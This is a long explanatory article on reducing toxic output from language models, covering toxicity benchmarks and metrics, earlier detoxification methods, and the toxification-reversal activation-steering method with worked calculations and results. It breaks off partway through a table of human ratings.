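# Reducing toxic text by steering a language model's activations with contrasting prompts

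## Toxic generation, prompt prefixes and how detoxification is scored

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, picking one, appending it and repeating. Models learn these probabilities from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, which includes insults, threats and slurs. Detoxification methods make a trained model less likely to produce such text. One family of these methods, activation steering, leaves the trained parameters unchanged and modifies the numbers that the model computes internally as it generates. We can find which numbers to change by running the model on the same prompt twice, first with a short prefix that encourages abuse and then with one that encourages politeness, and comparing the internal numbers.

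### Why a harmless opening can end in abuse

Toxic generation can become a problem even when little of the training text is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity scorer over the web pages used to train GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early detoxification research relied on. The scorer marked 4.3% of the documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit forums. It marked 2.1% as toxic in an open replica of the collection.

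A model learns from such text which words tend to follow which. An opening quotation mark and the words "full of" are both harmless, but on the web swearing follows them fairly often. Prompts of this kind were among the 1,225 that led all five models tested by Gehman and colleagues to produce highly toxic text.

The method of sampling words from a model's probabilities may also contribute to toxic output. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, gave GPT-2 ordinary story-writing prompts and found its output more toxic than its training text, which had an average toxicity of 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that GPT-2 spreads its probability slightly too evenly, so rare words, some of them toxic, appear more often than they should. Consistent with this, toxicity began to rise only when sampling included roughly the least likely tenth of the probability. With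 toxic prompts, however, toxic words were among the most likely.

The RealToxicityPrompts dataset turned this into a standard test. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 web sentences from each of four bands of toxicity and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became the prompts, 77,272 of them non-toxic and 21,744 toxic, with an average length of about a dozen tokens. Testers have the model continue each prompt 25 times, usually for up to 20 tokens, and score only the continuations. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and, more surprisingly, for 48% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-3, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, did no better (87% and 50%). The test suits base models, which only continue text, better than instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests.

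### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream.

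Every layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads working side by side, and these are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. A head multiplies the residual vector $x_j$ of each token by a matrix $W_V$, which yields a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It also computes weights $A_{ij}$ that fix how much token $i$ draws on each token $j$ up to and including itself. The head then forms the weighted average

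$$v_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V$$

and a second matrix, $W_O$, projects $v_i$ back to full length and adds it to the residual stream. Names differ here. Elhage and colleagues use "value vector" for $x_j W_V$, before the averaging, while the detoxification literature means $v_i$, the finished output of the head before $W_O$ acts on it. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 20 heads each, and so 720 value vectors in this second sense at every token.

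The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately and also adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into next-token probabilities. Any vector computed along the way is called an activation. The matrices are the weights, which stay the same for every input.

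A prefix is text placed before a prompt. Its tokens come before the one the model is currently continuing from, so it can affect the next word only through the attention heads.

### Scoring toxicity, fluency and variety

Most of the studies took their toxicity scores from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that readers would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The scores can be wrong, and they change between versions of the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

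Gehman and colleagues summarize toxicity with two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours complained that | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
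| On Tuesday the council | 0.12, 0.04, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.31 | no |
| She read the letter and | 0.02, 0.55, 0.90, 0.07 | 0.90 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.61, and toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Yet only three of the twelve texts are toxic, and the average score is 0.26. Both metrics describe the worst case, so drawing more continuations can raise them but never lower them. With 25 independent draws per prompt, a model that produced toxic text on just 3% of draws would have a toxicity probability of 53%, compared with GPT-2's 48%. Expected maximum toxicity can also change while toxicity probability stays the same. For example, lowering the 0.90 in the last row to 0.30 would reduce the row's maximum to 0.55 and expected maximum toxicity to 0.49, but toxicity probability would remain 0.67.

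A model that produced only full stops would do very well on both, so studies also report fluency, and the usual stand-in for it is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that some language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values commonly count as more fluent, although dull repetition can earn a low value too.

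Researchers use perplexity in two easily confused ways. Some measure the perplexity of the detoxified model's generated text under a larger, untouched model, typically GPT-2 XL. Others measure how well the detoxified model itself predicts ordinary human text, such as Wikipedia articles. Even within the first approach, only comparisons inside one study mean much, because values differ widely between papers. For unmodified GPT-2 Large continuing non-toxic prompts, scored by GPT-2 XL, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 25.45, while *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.29.

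A separate measure, distinct-n, tracks how varied the generated text is. It comes from work on chatbots that kept answering "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, counted the different single words (distinct-1) or word pairs (distinct-2) in the output and divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the dog" has five words, with three different words and three different pairs, so its distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 0.6. Detoxification studies typically compute distinct-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt and then average over prompts.

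### Clean text and extra models

The earliest detoxification methods either trained the model further or used other models to correct its output. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), continues a model's training on text from a chosen domain, which for detoxification is text that a classifier has rated clean. GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a smaller model that can predict tokens for either toxic or clean text, and applies Bayes' rule to the two predictions to estimate how likely each candidate token is to keep the text clean. DExperts trains one small model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then multiplies the difference between their logits by a strength factor and adds the result to the main model's logits.

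Liu and colleagues compared all three on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.36 with DAPT, 0.22 with GeDi and 0.13 with DExperts. Perplexity rose from 25 to 31, 60 and 32 respectively. DExperts reduced toxicity the most and raised perplexity only slightly more than DAPT, but all three methods need labelled or filtered text and training before use.

### Self-debiasing

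Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, asked whether the model could do without the helpers. They first tested whether a plain language model can recognize toxicity, by giving it a text and asking whether the text contained, for example, a threat. Averaged over six attributes, GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL agreed 87.3% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, so a method built on this ability should work best on larger models.

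Their method, self-debiasing, runs the model on two inputs at every step. One is the plain prompt $x$. The other puts a negative prefix in front of it, a sentence announcing that the following text contains an undesirable attribute $y$, for example "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The prefix makes toxic words more likely, and that is how the method detects them. For each candidate token $w$ it computes

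$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{prefix}_y, x)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the prefix made the token likelier. The method then rescales the original probabilities,

$$\tilde p(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta(w))\; p(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

so that tokens which the prefix did not favour keep their weight and the others lose some. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing happens, and as it grows the penalty approaches an outright ban. In the experiments $\alpha$ never went below 0.01, because a single correct token with a probability of zero would make perplexity infinite.

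Suppose only three words can follow "He told me I was": "stupid" with probability 0.10, "late" with 0.50 and "right" with 0.40. When the negative prefix is added before the prompt, the probabilities become 0.15, 0.47 and 0.38. Only "stupid" becomes more likely, so only its $\Delta$ is negative (−0.05), and the method penalises only that word.

| Strength | "stupid" | "late" | "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
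| λ = 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| λ = 10 | 6.3% | 52.0% | 41.6% |
| λ = 50 | 0.9% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| λ = 100 (floor of 0.01 applies) | 0.1% | 55.5% | 44.4% |

The ratio of "late" to "right" stays at five to four throughout. This is Schick and colleagues' main reason for prompting for toxic text and subtracting its effect instead of simply asking for clean text. A sentence saying that what follows is *not* racist makes readers expect something about racism, and it shifts the probability of every word accordingly. Language models of the time also handled negation badly. To suppress several attributes at once, the method runs one prefix for each and penalises a token by its most negative $\Delta$ across the prefixes.

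The test used GPT-2 XL on the 1,225 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with prefixes for six attributes together. The perplexity below is the model's own perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Continuations scored as toxic | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| with λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| with λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| with λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |

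Crowdworkers then judged continuations of 100 of these prompts at $\lambda = 100$. They rated 39.0% of the ordinary output toxic and 19.7% of the self-debiased output. Perspective's figures for the same prompts were much higher, at 69% and 31%, but self-debiasing reduced toxicity by roughly half on both measures. The crowdworkers also rated 87.0% of the self-debiased texts fluent, against 83.3% of the ordinary ones, although perplexity had risen by a fifth, which would suggest lower fluency.

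The method has several weaknesses, some of which Schick and colleagues acknowledge. It often suppresses harmless words, it scores each word without accounting for what will come after it, and every additional attribute requires another run of the model. It also barely affects rare words, because the formula uses the absolute difference between two probabilities. If the prefix raises a slur's probability from 0.1% to 0.4%, that probability has quadrupled, but $\Delta$ is only −0.003, and the slur keeps 74% of its weight even at $\lambda = 100$. This limit is especially important if Xu and colleagues are right that harmless prompts lead to toxic text through unlikely words.

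### From output probabilities to activations

Self-debiasing changes the output probabilities after the model has computed them. By then, the attention heads have copied information from the prefix to the current token in layer after layer, and the MLP blocks have processed it. The contrast between the two runs is therefore already present inside the model as a difference between vectors, which can be subtracted there. Leong and colleagues did this with toxification reversal, which compares the value vectors under a negative and a positive prefix and pushes each head away from the negative direction. Part of their motivation was that changing the output probabilities can damage fluency, though crowdworkers' judgments of self-debiasing suggest that the damage need not be large.

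An earlier method, PPLM, also changed the model's activations, using a toxicity classifier's gradients to choose the direction. Gehman and colleagues measured it at 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Steering with two contrasting prompts gets the direction without a classifier or gradients.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a trained model by what they change: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. Contrasting texts can be used to change either the weights or the activations. Online steering computes a new direction $d_t$ for the current prompt at every generated token and replaces an activation $h_t$ with $h_t - d_t$. This adapts to the context but requires extra computation for as long as the model runs. Offline steering computes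 a single steering vector $d$ beforehand from a set of example texts and applies it to every prompt, so the extra computation at each step is little more than an addition. Weight editing also extracts toxic directions in advance, but permanently removes them from the model's weight matrices. The edited model runs at its ordinary speed, but restoring the old behaviour requires a copy of the old weights.

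## How toxification reversal steers a model with two opposed prompts

Leong and colleagues presented toxification reversal in December 2023. To generate each token, the model processes the text so far three times, once with a negative prefix, once with a positive prefix, and once with no prefix.

### Two passes for one token

The negative prefix begins with "The following text is abusive, harmful" and continues with five more adjectives, including "racist" and "toxic". The positive prefix begins with "The following text is kind, polite" and adds three more. Leong and colleagues based the wording on Perspective API's definition of toxicity and kept it simple. Other prefixes reduced toxicity by different amounts, but the researchers did not search for the best one.

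Suppose the prompt is "The neighbours complained that". The next token comes about as follows.

1. In the first pass, the model runs the prompt behind each prefix, with both versions in one batch. The method records the value vector of every head at the last token, "that", and ignores what the two runs predict.
2. For every head, the method subtracts the positive run's vector from the negative run's.
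3. In the second pass, the model runs the plain prompt. At each layer the method corrects the value vectors of the last token before the output matrix $W_O$ projects them into the residual stream.
4. The model samples a token from the corrected run and appends it to all three versions of the text.

Because of the last step, the negative run never continues from its own abusive text. Its input is a hostile prompt followed by the text the corrected model has written so far, and only that prompt's effect on the next token matters.

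Write $v^-$, $v^+$ and $v$ for the value vectors of one head at the last token in the negative, positive and plain runs. The toxification direction and the simplest possible correction are

$$\Delta v = v^- - v^+, \qquad v^{\text{new}} = v - \Delta v$$

In GPT-2 Large this gives 720 directions of 64 numbers each, or 46,080 numbers for every generated token. (The sign is the reverse of the one in self-debiasing, where a negative difference marked a word as toxic.)

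The correction applies only to the last token because the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at that position. The earlier positions hold context that the attention heads look up, such as who is speaking and what the complaint was about. Leong and colleagues argue that changing those positions would pull the continuation away from its context. The last token is also the same word in all three runs, so the activations being subtracted are comparable.

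The corrections build up from layer to layer. A shift in layer 5 changes the residual stream that every later layer takes as input, so by layer 20 the plain run's activations already differ from what they would be without corrections. But the $\Delta v$ for layer 20 comes from the two prefixed runs, which contain no corrections. The method can therefore subtract the effects of the same difference more than once, and the total correction may be larger than one would expect from the formula for a single head.

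### Why the correction goes into attention heads

A prefix affects later tokens only through attention, so the MLP blocks' outputs differ between the two prefixed runs only because attention has already given them different inputs. In the upper layers, heads attend both to the prefix itself and to prompt tokens whose vectors the prefix changed in lower layers, and $\Delta v$ includes the differences from both.

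It is also practical to steer each head separately, with its own direction and strength, because the heads in a layer are independent and additive, as Elhage and colleagues showed. Code usually joins the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix, but multiplying each output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results gives the same answer. Subtracting $\Delta v$ from one head's output therefore changes what the layer's attention block adds to the residual stream by exactly $-\Delta v\,W_O$, regardless of the other heads' outputs.

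Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, link prompts and changes to activations more formally. They prove that, for one attention head with the surrounding vectors held fixed, changing an existing token's vector can reproduce exactly the head output that an added prompt token would have produced. The proof requires a mild condition, that some change to the vector can alter how much attention the token receives without altering what it contributes. The match is exact for a family of current-token vectors, and the error bound grows in proportion to the distance from that family. Toxification reversal is a simpler case because it edits the head's output directly instead of one of the head's input tokens. However, the theorem covers only a single layer and does not establish that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model.

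*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a successor method, has the most direct test of attention heads against MLP blocks. It compared difference vectors taken from attention with vectors taken from four points in and around the MLP block. On 100 toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability was 53% with the attention vectors and between 76% and 93% with the others. The unmodified model scored 86% on the paper's full set of toxic prompts, so the MLP versions did little or nothing to reduce toxicity.

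That test is less decisive than it looks. Perplexity reached 1,271 at one of the MLP points, which suggests the step was far too large for that part of the network. An MLP block typically has four times as many inner units as the residual stream has dimensions, so a steering strength that suits attention may not suit the MLP. Leong and colleagues note that Geva and others reduced toxicity in 2022 by promoting harmless updates from the MLP blocks. So although this method seems to work only at the attention heads, other methods can work elsewhere.

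*Head Pursuit* (2025) also provides some evidence from a newer model, Mistral. It used a list of toxic words to find heads associated with toxicity, then reversed the sign of the outputs of 8, 16 or 32 of them. After this change, Mistral produced toxic words less often, including words held back from the list. Toxification reversal instead corrects all the heads and relies on $\Delta v$ being small for heads that have little to do with toxicity.

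### What the positive prefix cancels

The method could omit the positive prefix and compare the negative run with the plain one, but the difference would then include effects other than the suggestion of abuse. A negative prefix also signals that a text follows and draws attention away from the prompt.

A simplified calculation shows how the positive prefix helps. Suppose a head gives a share $\pi$ of its attention to the prefix, and let $p^-$ be the average of what it reads there. If the prompt's own vectors are the same in every run, the rest of the attention still yields the plain output $v$, scaled down:

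$$v^- = (1-\pi)\,v + \pi\,p^-$$

With a positive prefix that attracts the same share, $v^+ = (1-\pi)\,v + \pi\,p^+$. The two possible differences are then

$$v^- - v = \pi\,(p^- - v), \qquad v^- - v^+ = \pi\,(p^- - p^+)$$

The difference between the negatively prefixed run and the plain run still contains $v$, the head's output for the prompt. Subtracting this difference from $v$ would give $(1+\pi)\,v - \pi\,p^-$, which exaggerates the prompt and removes everything the prefix contributed, including its harmless opening words. Taking the difference between the two prefixed runs instead cancels the prompt and whatever $p^-$ and $p^+$ have in common, such as the effect of "The following text is", and leaves roughly the contrast between the adjectives.

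In a real model the cancellation is only approximate. The negative prefix is longer, so the attention shares may not be equal, and above the first layer the prefixes have already changed the prompt's vectors. The cancellation still seems to help. When Leong and colleagues adjusted the strengths so that toxicity was about equal, they measured a perplexity of 13.7 with the positive prefix and 15.8 without it.

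Using only the positive prefix, which asks for polite text, may not work on GPT-2 Large because it has 774 million parameters. Leong and colleagues cite *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which found that the ability to avoid harmful output on instruction emerged at 22 billion parameters.

That threshold has since come down. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, found the ability in a safety-trained model of 3.8 billion parameters, though they tested it on stereotypes, not toxic text. Their 1-billion-parameter model got worse when told to avoid bias, and GPT-2 at 774 million could not answer in the right format. The argument for two prefixes therefore still holds for the model Leong and colleagues used, but it is weaker for small models with modern safety training,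 where an instruction to be polite may already reduce toxicity somewhat.

### Scaling the shift for each head

Subtracting the plain difference treats a head that barely reacts to the prefixes by the same rule as one that reacts strongly. Leong and colleagues wanted to put more emphasis on the heads most likely to make the text toxic, so they added two scaling factors. One grows with the size of the difference:

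$$\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert \Delta v \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert \Delta v \rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. They take a large gap between the two runs as a sign that the head carries much of the toxification. Since the correction is already proportional to $\Delta v$, this factor makes it grow faster than in proportion.

The other factor measures how far the plain run already resembles the negative prefix:

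$$\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 1 + \max\{0,\ \cos(v,\ v^-_{\text{prefix}})\}$$

Here $v^-_{\text{prefix}}$ is the same head's value vector at the final token of the negative prefix, before the prompt begins, where the head can attend to all seven adjectives. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The formula treats negative values as 0, so it neither increases nor reduces the push on a head whose output is unlike the prefix.

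Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so $v^-_{\text{prefix}}$ is the same for every prompt. The rest of the correction changes at every token. The cosine is a fairly crude signal, because a head that produced nearly the same vector for any text would score high whether or not the text was hostile.

Two exponents, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set how much the factors matter:

$$v^{\text{new}} = v - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{\alpha}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{\beta}\,\Delta v$$

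Leong and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.8 and eight values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.6. Raising either one lowers toxicity but raises perplexity, so they chose $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$ as a compromise between low toxicity and fluency.

Both factors are at least 1, so with positive exponents they can only strengthen the correction. Even at $\alpha = \beta = 0$, the method subtracts all of $\Delta v$. At the chosen settings, the similarity factor multiplies the correction by at most $2^{0.6}$, about 1.5, while the size factor has no upper limit. Yi and colleagues lowered the exponents to 0.1 and 0.2 for Llama models in their own version of the method, so the chosen values may not carry over between model families.

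The final step restores the original length:

$$v^{\text{new}} \leftarrow v^{\text{new}} \cdot \frac{\lVert v \rVert_2}{\lVert v^{\text{new}} \rVert_2}$$

In this formula, $v$ and $v^{\text{new}}$ are the outputs of all the heads in the layer, joined end to end. The output matrix was trained on vectors of a certain size, and the rescaling keeps the corrected vectors close to that size.

### A worked example

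Suppose a layer has a single head whose value vector has two numbers. At the last token, this vector is (0.9, 0.5) in the negative run, (0.7, 0.4) in the positive run and (0.8, 0.6) in the plain run. At the end of the negative prefix, the vector is (1, 0).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | (0.9, 0.5) − (0.7, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Its length | √(0.2² + 0.1²) | 0.224 |
| Size factor | 1.224 to the power 0.4 | 1.084 |
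| Cosine of (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) | 0.8 / (1 × 1) | 0.8 |
| Similarity factor | 1.8 to the power 0.6 | 1.423 |
| Combined multiplier | 1.084 × 1.423 | 1.542 |
| Scaled shift | 1.542 × (0.2, 0.1) | (0.31, 0.15) |
| Corrected vector | (0.8, 0.6) − (0.31, 0.15) | (0.49, 0.45) |
| Its length | √(0.49² + 0.45²) | 0.66 |
| Rescaled to the original length of 1 | (0.49, 0.45) / 0.66 | (0.74, 0.67) |

The first number, on the axis of the negative prefix, has dropped from 0.80 to 0.74. The second has risen from 0.60 to 0.67, although the method subtracted from both. Most of the shift was along the plain vector and only shortened it, and the rescaling restored its length. The net effect is a turn of about five degrees away from the negative prefix. With both exponents at zero, the turn would have been about three degrees.

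When there are several heads, the method rescales them all by the same factor to restore their total length, so the correction can also change each head's share of the layer's output. If we add a second head whose plain output is (0.6, 0.8) and whose output is the same in both prefixed runs, the total length is 1.41 before the correction and 1.20 after it, so the method multiplies both heads by 1.18. The corrected head ends at a length of 0.78 and the second at 1.18, though both started at 1. In this case the correction has both turned the first head and reduced its share of the output.

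### What the method requires

Toxification reversal reads and overwrites value vectors while the model runs, so it can be used with a model whose weights are on the user's own machine, but not through a commercial interface that only accepts and returns text. Self-debiasing needs only the next-token probabilities.

The method also processes three sequences for each token instead of one, and two of them are longer because they include a prefix. The correction at a given layer depends only on value vectors from that layer, so a program could run the three sequences in parallel instead of one after another, but it would still have to process all three.

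Toxification reversal may not need to correct every token. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering over a short span, sometimes only the final token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less harm to the model's general abilities. They used existing steering methods and did not test directions recomputed from two opposed prompts, so it is not known whether toxification reversal could stop early.

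The most serious requirement is that the model has learned to respond to the negative prefix, because the method can remove only what that prefix brings out. If the prefix does not change a head's output in the direction of some kind of abuse, $\Delta v$ has no component in that direction, and no choice of exponents will help because they only scale $\Delta v$.

The method can miss toxic text that the model has not linked to words like "racist" or "abusive". For example, members of a hate group might use a number as a code. A model that learned the code from forums where nobody used those words could write it in a fitting context, but the negative prefix would not make the code more likely, so the method would not suppress it. Leong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the link can also be missing because a model is too small or has forgotten it. They warn that the method may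 not suit models with little capacity.

An experiment by Schick and colleagues suggests that the prefix's wording can matter a lot. When they asked smaller models whether a text contained "toxic language", without explaining the term, the models did no better than chance. They did better when asked about "offensive, abusive or hateful language". A prefix with seven adjectives is therefore probably safer than one that relies on the word "toxic", but the effect of each adjective still depends on what the model associates with it.

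Safety training can complicate matters further. Liu, Xue and colleagues also told their models to give biased answers. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models mostly complied and became less fair on every task, but the 3.8-billion-parameter model became fairer on a test of gendered pronouns, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 became fairer on questions about religion and physical appearance. If a negative prefix likewise made a model less toxic, $\Delta v$ would point away from toxic text, and subtracting it would make the model more toxic.

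A prefix containing the word "racist" may also be associated too broadly, with discussions of racism as well as racist remarks. The subtraction does not separate the two, so it can remove valid content, which Leong and colleagues list as a risk of their method.

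## What the toxification reversal experiments found

Leong and colleagues tested toxification reversal on one model, GPT-2 Large, in 2023. The method more than halved the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic text, but it modestly raised perplexity. It reduced toxicity much less on toxic prompts.

### The prompts and the scorer

The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts and dropped those without a toxicity score, which left 9,907. The 7,785 prompts that scored below 0.5 counted as non-toxic, and the other 2,122 counted as toxic. Each method generated 25 continuations of 5 to 20 tokens for every prompt, using nucleus sampling, which picks each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. This excludes the unlikely words that Xu and colleagues linked to toxicity on ordinary prompts, so the plain model's text is probably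 somewhat less toxic here than it would be with unrestricted sampling.

Each method produces almost 250,000 continuations in this test, which would take nearly three hours to score at the Perspective API's typical limit of 25 requests a second. Leong and colleagues therefore trained their own scorer, based on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, to reproduce Perspective's scores. They trained it on 90,000 RealToxicityPrompts texts outside the test, and it scores 27,000 texts a second. Its accuracy on held-out texts was 94.87%, but this measures agreement with Perspective, whose scores only estimate what people would find toxic.

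Toxicity probability magnifies small scoring errors. A scorer that wrongly flagged 1% of clean continuations, with independent errors, would give a toxicity probability of 22% for a model that never produced toxic text. The real error rate on this output must be lower than 1%, since one method scored 10%, but gaps of a percentage point or two are still weak evidence of a real difference between methods.

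### Results beside the earlier methods

Perplexity in this table is that of the generated text under GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 38.2% | 11.29 | 84.2% | 11.85 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 13.14 | 62.5% | 13.77 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 32.3% | 13.20 | 80.6% | 14.21 |
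| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 23.1% | 18.08 | 69.8% | 19.86 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 21.09 | 65.5% | 23.32 |
| DAPT | 18.9% | 19.72 | 57.0% | 22.47 |
| GeDi | 24.8% | 38.21 | 34.2% | 47.42 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 12.55 | 42.2% | 13.59 |

Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.457 to 0.329 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.759 to 0.607 on toxic ones.

Toxification reversal most clearly outperforms self-debiasing, the other method that needs only prompts. At λ = 10, self-debiasing has almost the same perplexity as toxification reversal but nearly twice the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts. At λ = 100, its toxicity is close to that of toxification reversal, but its perplexity is 21. Self-debiasing may be capable of somewhat better results, because Leong and colleagues tested it with their own single negative prefix, whereas Schick and colleagues had combined six prefixes for six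 kinds of toxicity.

Leong and colleagues also write that their method beats fine-tuning on both toxicity and perplexity. Its perplexity is better by a wide margin. On toxicity, it beats DAPT only on non-toxic prompts, by 1.4 points, which is barely more than sampling noise would explain. DAPT is ahead by 5.5 points on toxic prompts, too large a gap to be noise. The claim holds against another fine-tuned model, which had learned to write clean text after a special label, but that model did worse than no detoxification, at 42.0% on non-toxic prompts.

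Rewriting the text after generation also worked badly. When GPT-2 wrote freely and a separate model rewrote its output politely, toxicity probability fell only to 34.1% and perplexity rose to 32.87. The researchers suspect that rewriting weakened the connection between each continuation and its prompt, which GPT-2 XL was given when it scored the continuation.

That leaves DExperts, which has lower toxicity than toxification reversal and also lower perplexity, on both sets of prompts.

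### Whether the scores flatter DExperts and GeDi

In defense of their method, Leong and colleagues point out that DExperts runs three models with 2,322 million parameters in total, while toxification reversal runs one with 774 million. They also argue that the scores of DExperts and GeDi are very likely inflated, because both rely on extra models trained to recognize toxic text, and these may have learned the same patterns as the automatic scorer. A detoxified model could then avoid the toxic text that the scorer detects and still write toxic text that it misses. The researchers report seeing such misses more often when they read the two methods' output, but they give no counts.

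The mechanism is plausible because Liu and colleagues trained the two helper models of DExperts on human-labelled comments from a Jigsaw competition, and Jigsaw also built Perspective. But the same suspicion applies more strongly to DAPT, which was trained on the 2% of a web collection that Perspective had rated least toxic, and Leong and colleagues do not discount DAPT's scores.

If the imitation scorer gave DExperts and GeDi especially favorable scores, their advantage should be smaller in the original DExperts experiments, which used Perspective. Plain GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts differed between the two studies (52% and 38%), so the fair comparison is the proportion by which each method reduced it.

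| Method | Cut in toxicity probability, scored by Perspective (Liu and colleagues) | Cut, scored by the imitation (Leong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 75% | 74% |
| GeDi | 58% | 35% |
| DAPT | 31% | 51% |

DExperts did equally well with either scorer. GeDi did worse with the imitation scorer, while DAPT did better. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, later reran several methods on GPT-2 Large and scored them with Perspective. DExperts scored 8.9% and toxification reversal 23.5%, so the gap remained. But DExperts had a perplexity of 74, compared with 41 for toxification reversal and 27 for the plain model, so its fluency advantage in the 2023 table may not be robust.

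DExperts could still be exploiting blind spots in Perspective, and only human readers can settle that. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared human ratings with Perspective scores for several other detoxification methods. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Many mentioned an identity group. For these methods, the remaining high scores made the models look more toxic than they were. Leong and colleagues are worried about the opposite error, toxic texts with low scores, which this finding does not rule out. But Welbl and colleagues also found that average human ratings fell broadly in step with Perspective's, including for a method that filtered output with a classifier trained on labelled comments. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues had three crowdworkers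 judge each of 960 pairs of continuations, and the raters picked DExperts as less toxic more often than plain GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT or GeDi.

The inflation argument has a sensible mechanism but little evidence behind it, so it is not enough reason to dismiss a lead of 7.5 points on non-toxic prompts and 20 points on toxic ones.

### What the human raters preferred

Leong and colleagues ran their own human comparison. They took 150 samples, 50 for each of three rival methods, and asked three graduate students which of two continuations of the same prompt was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more coherent with the prompt. The students could also call a tie.

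| Rival | Question | Toxification reversal better | Tie | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Less toxic | 26.8% | 63.4% | 9.8% |
| DAPT | More fluent | 17.1% | 65.0% | 17.9% |
| DAPT | More coherent | 26.0% | 51.2% | 22.8% |
| DExperts | Less toxic | 18.8% | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| DExperts | More fluent | 23.1% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| DExperts | More coherent | 26.5% | 55.6% | 17.9% |
| Self-debiasing | Less toxic | 25.6% | 64.3% | 10.1% |
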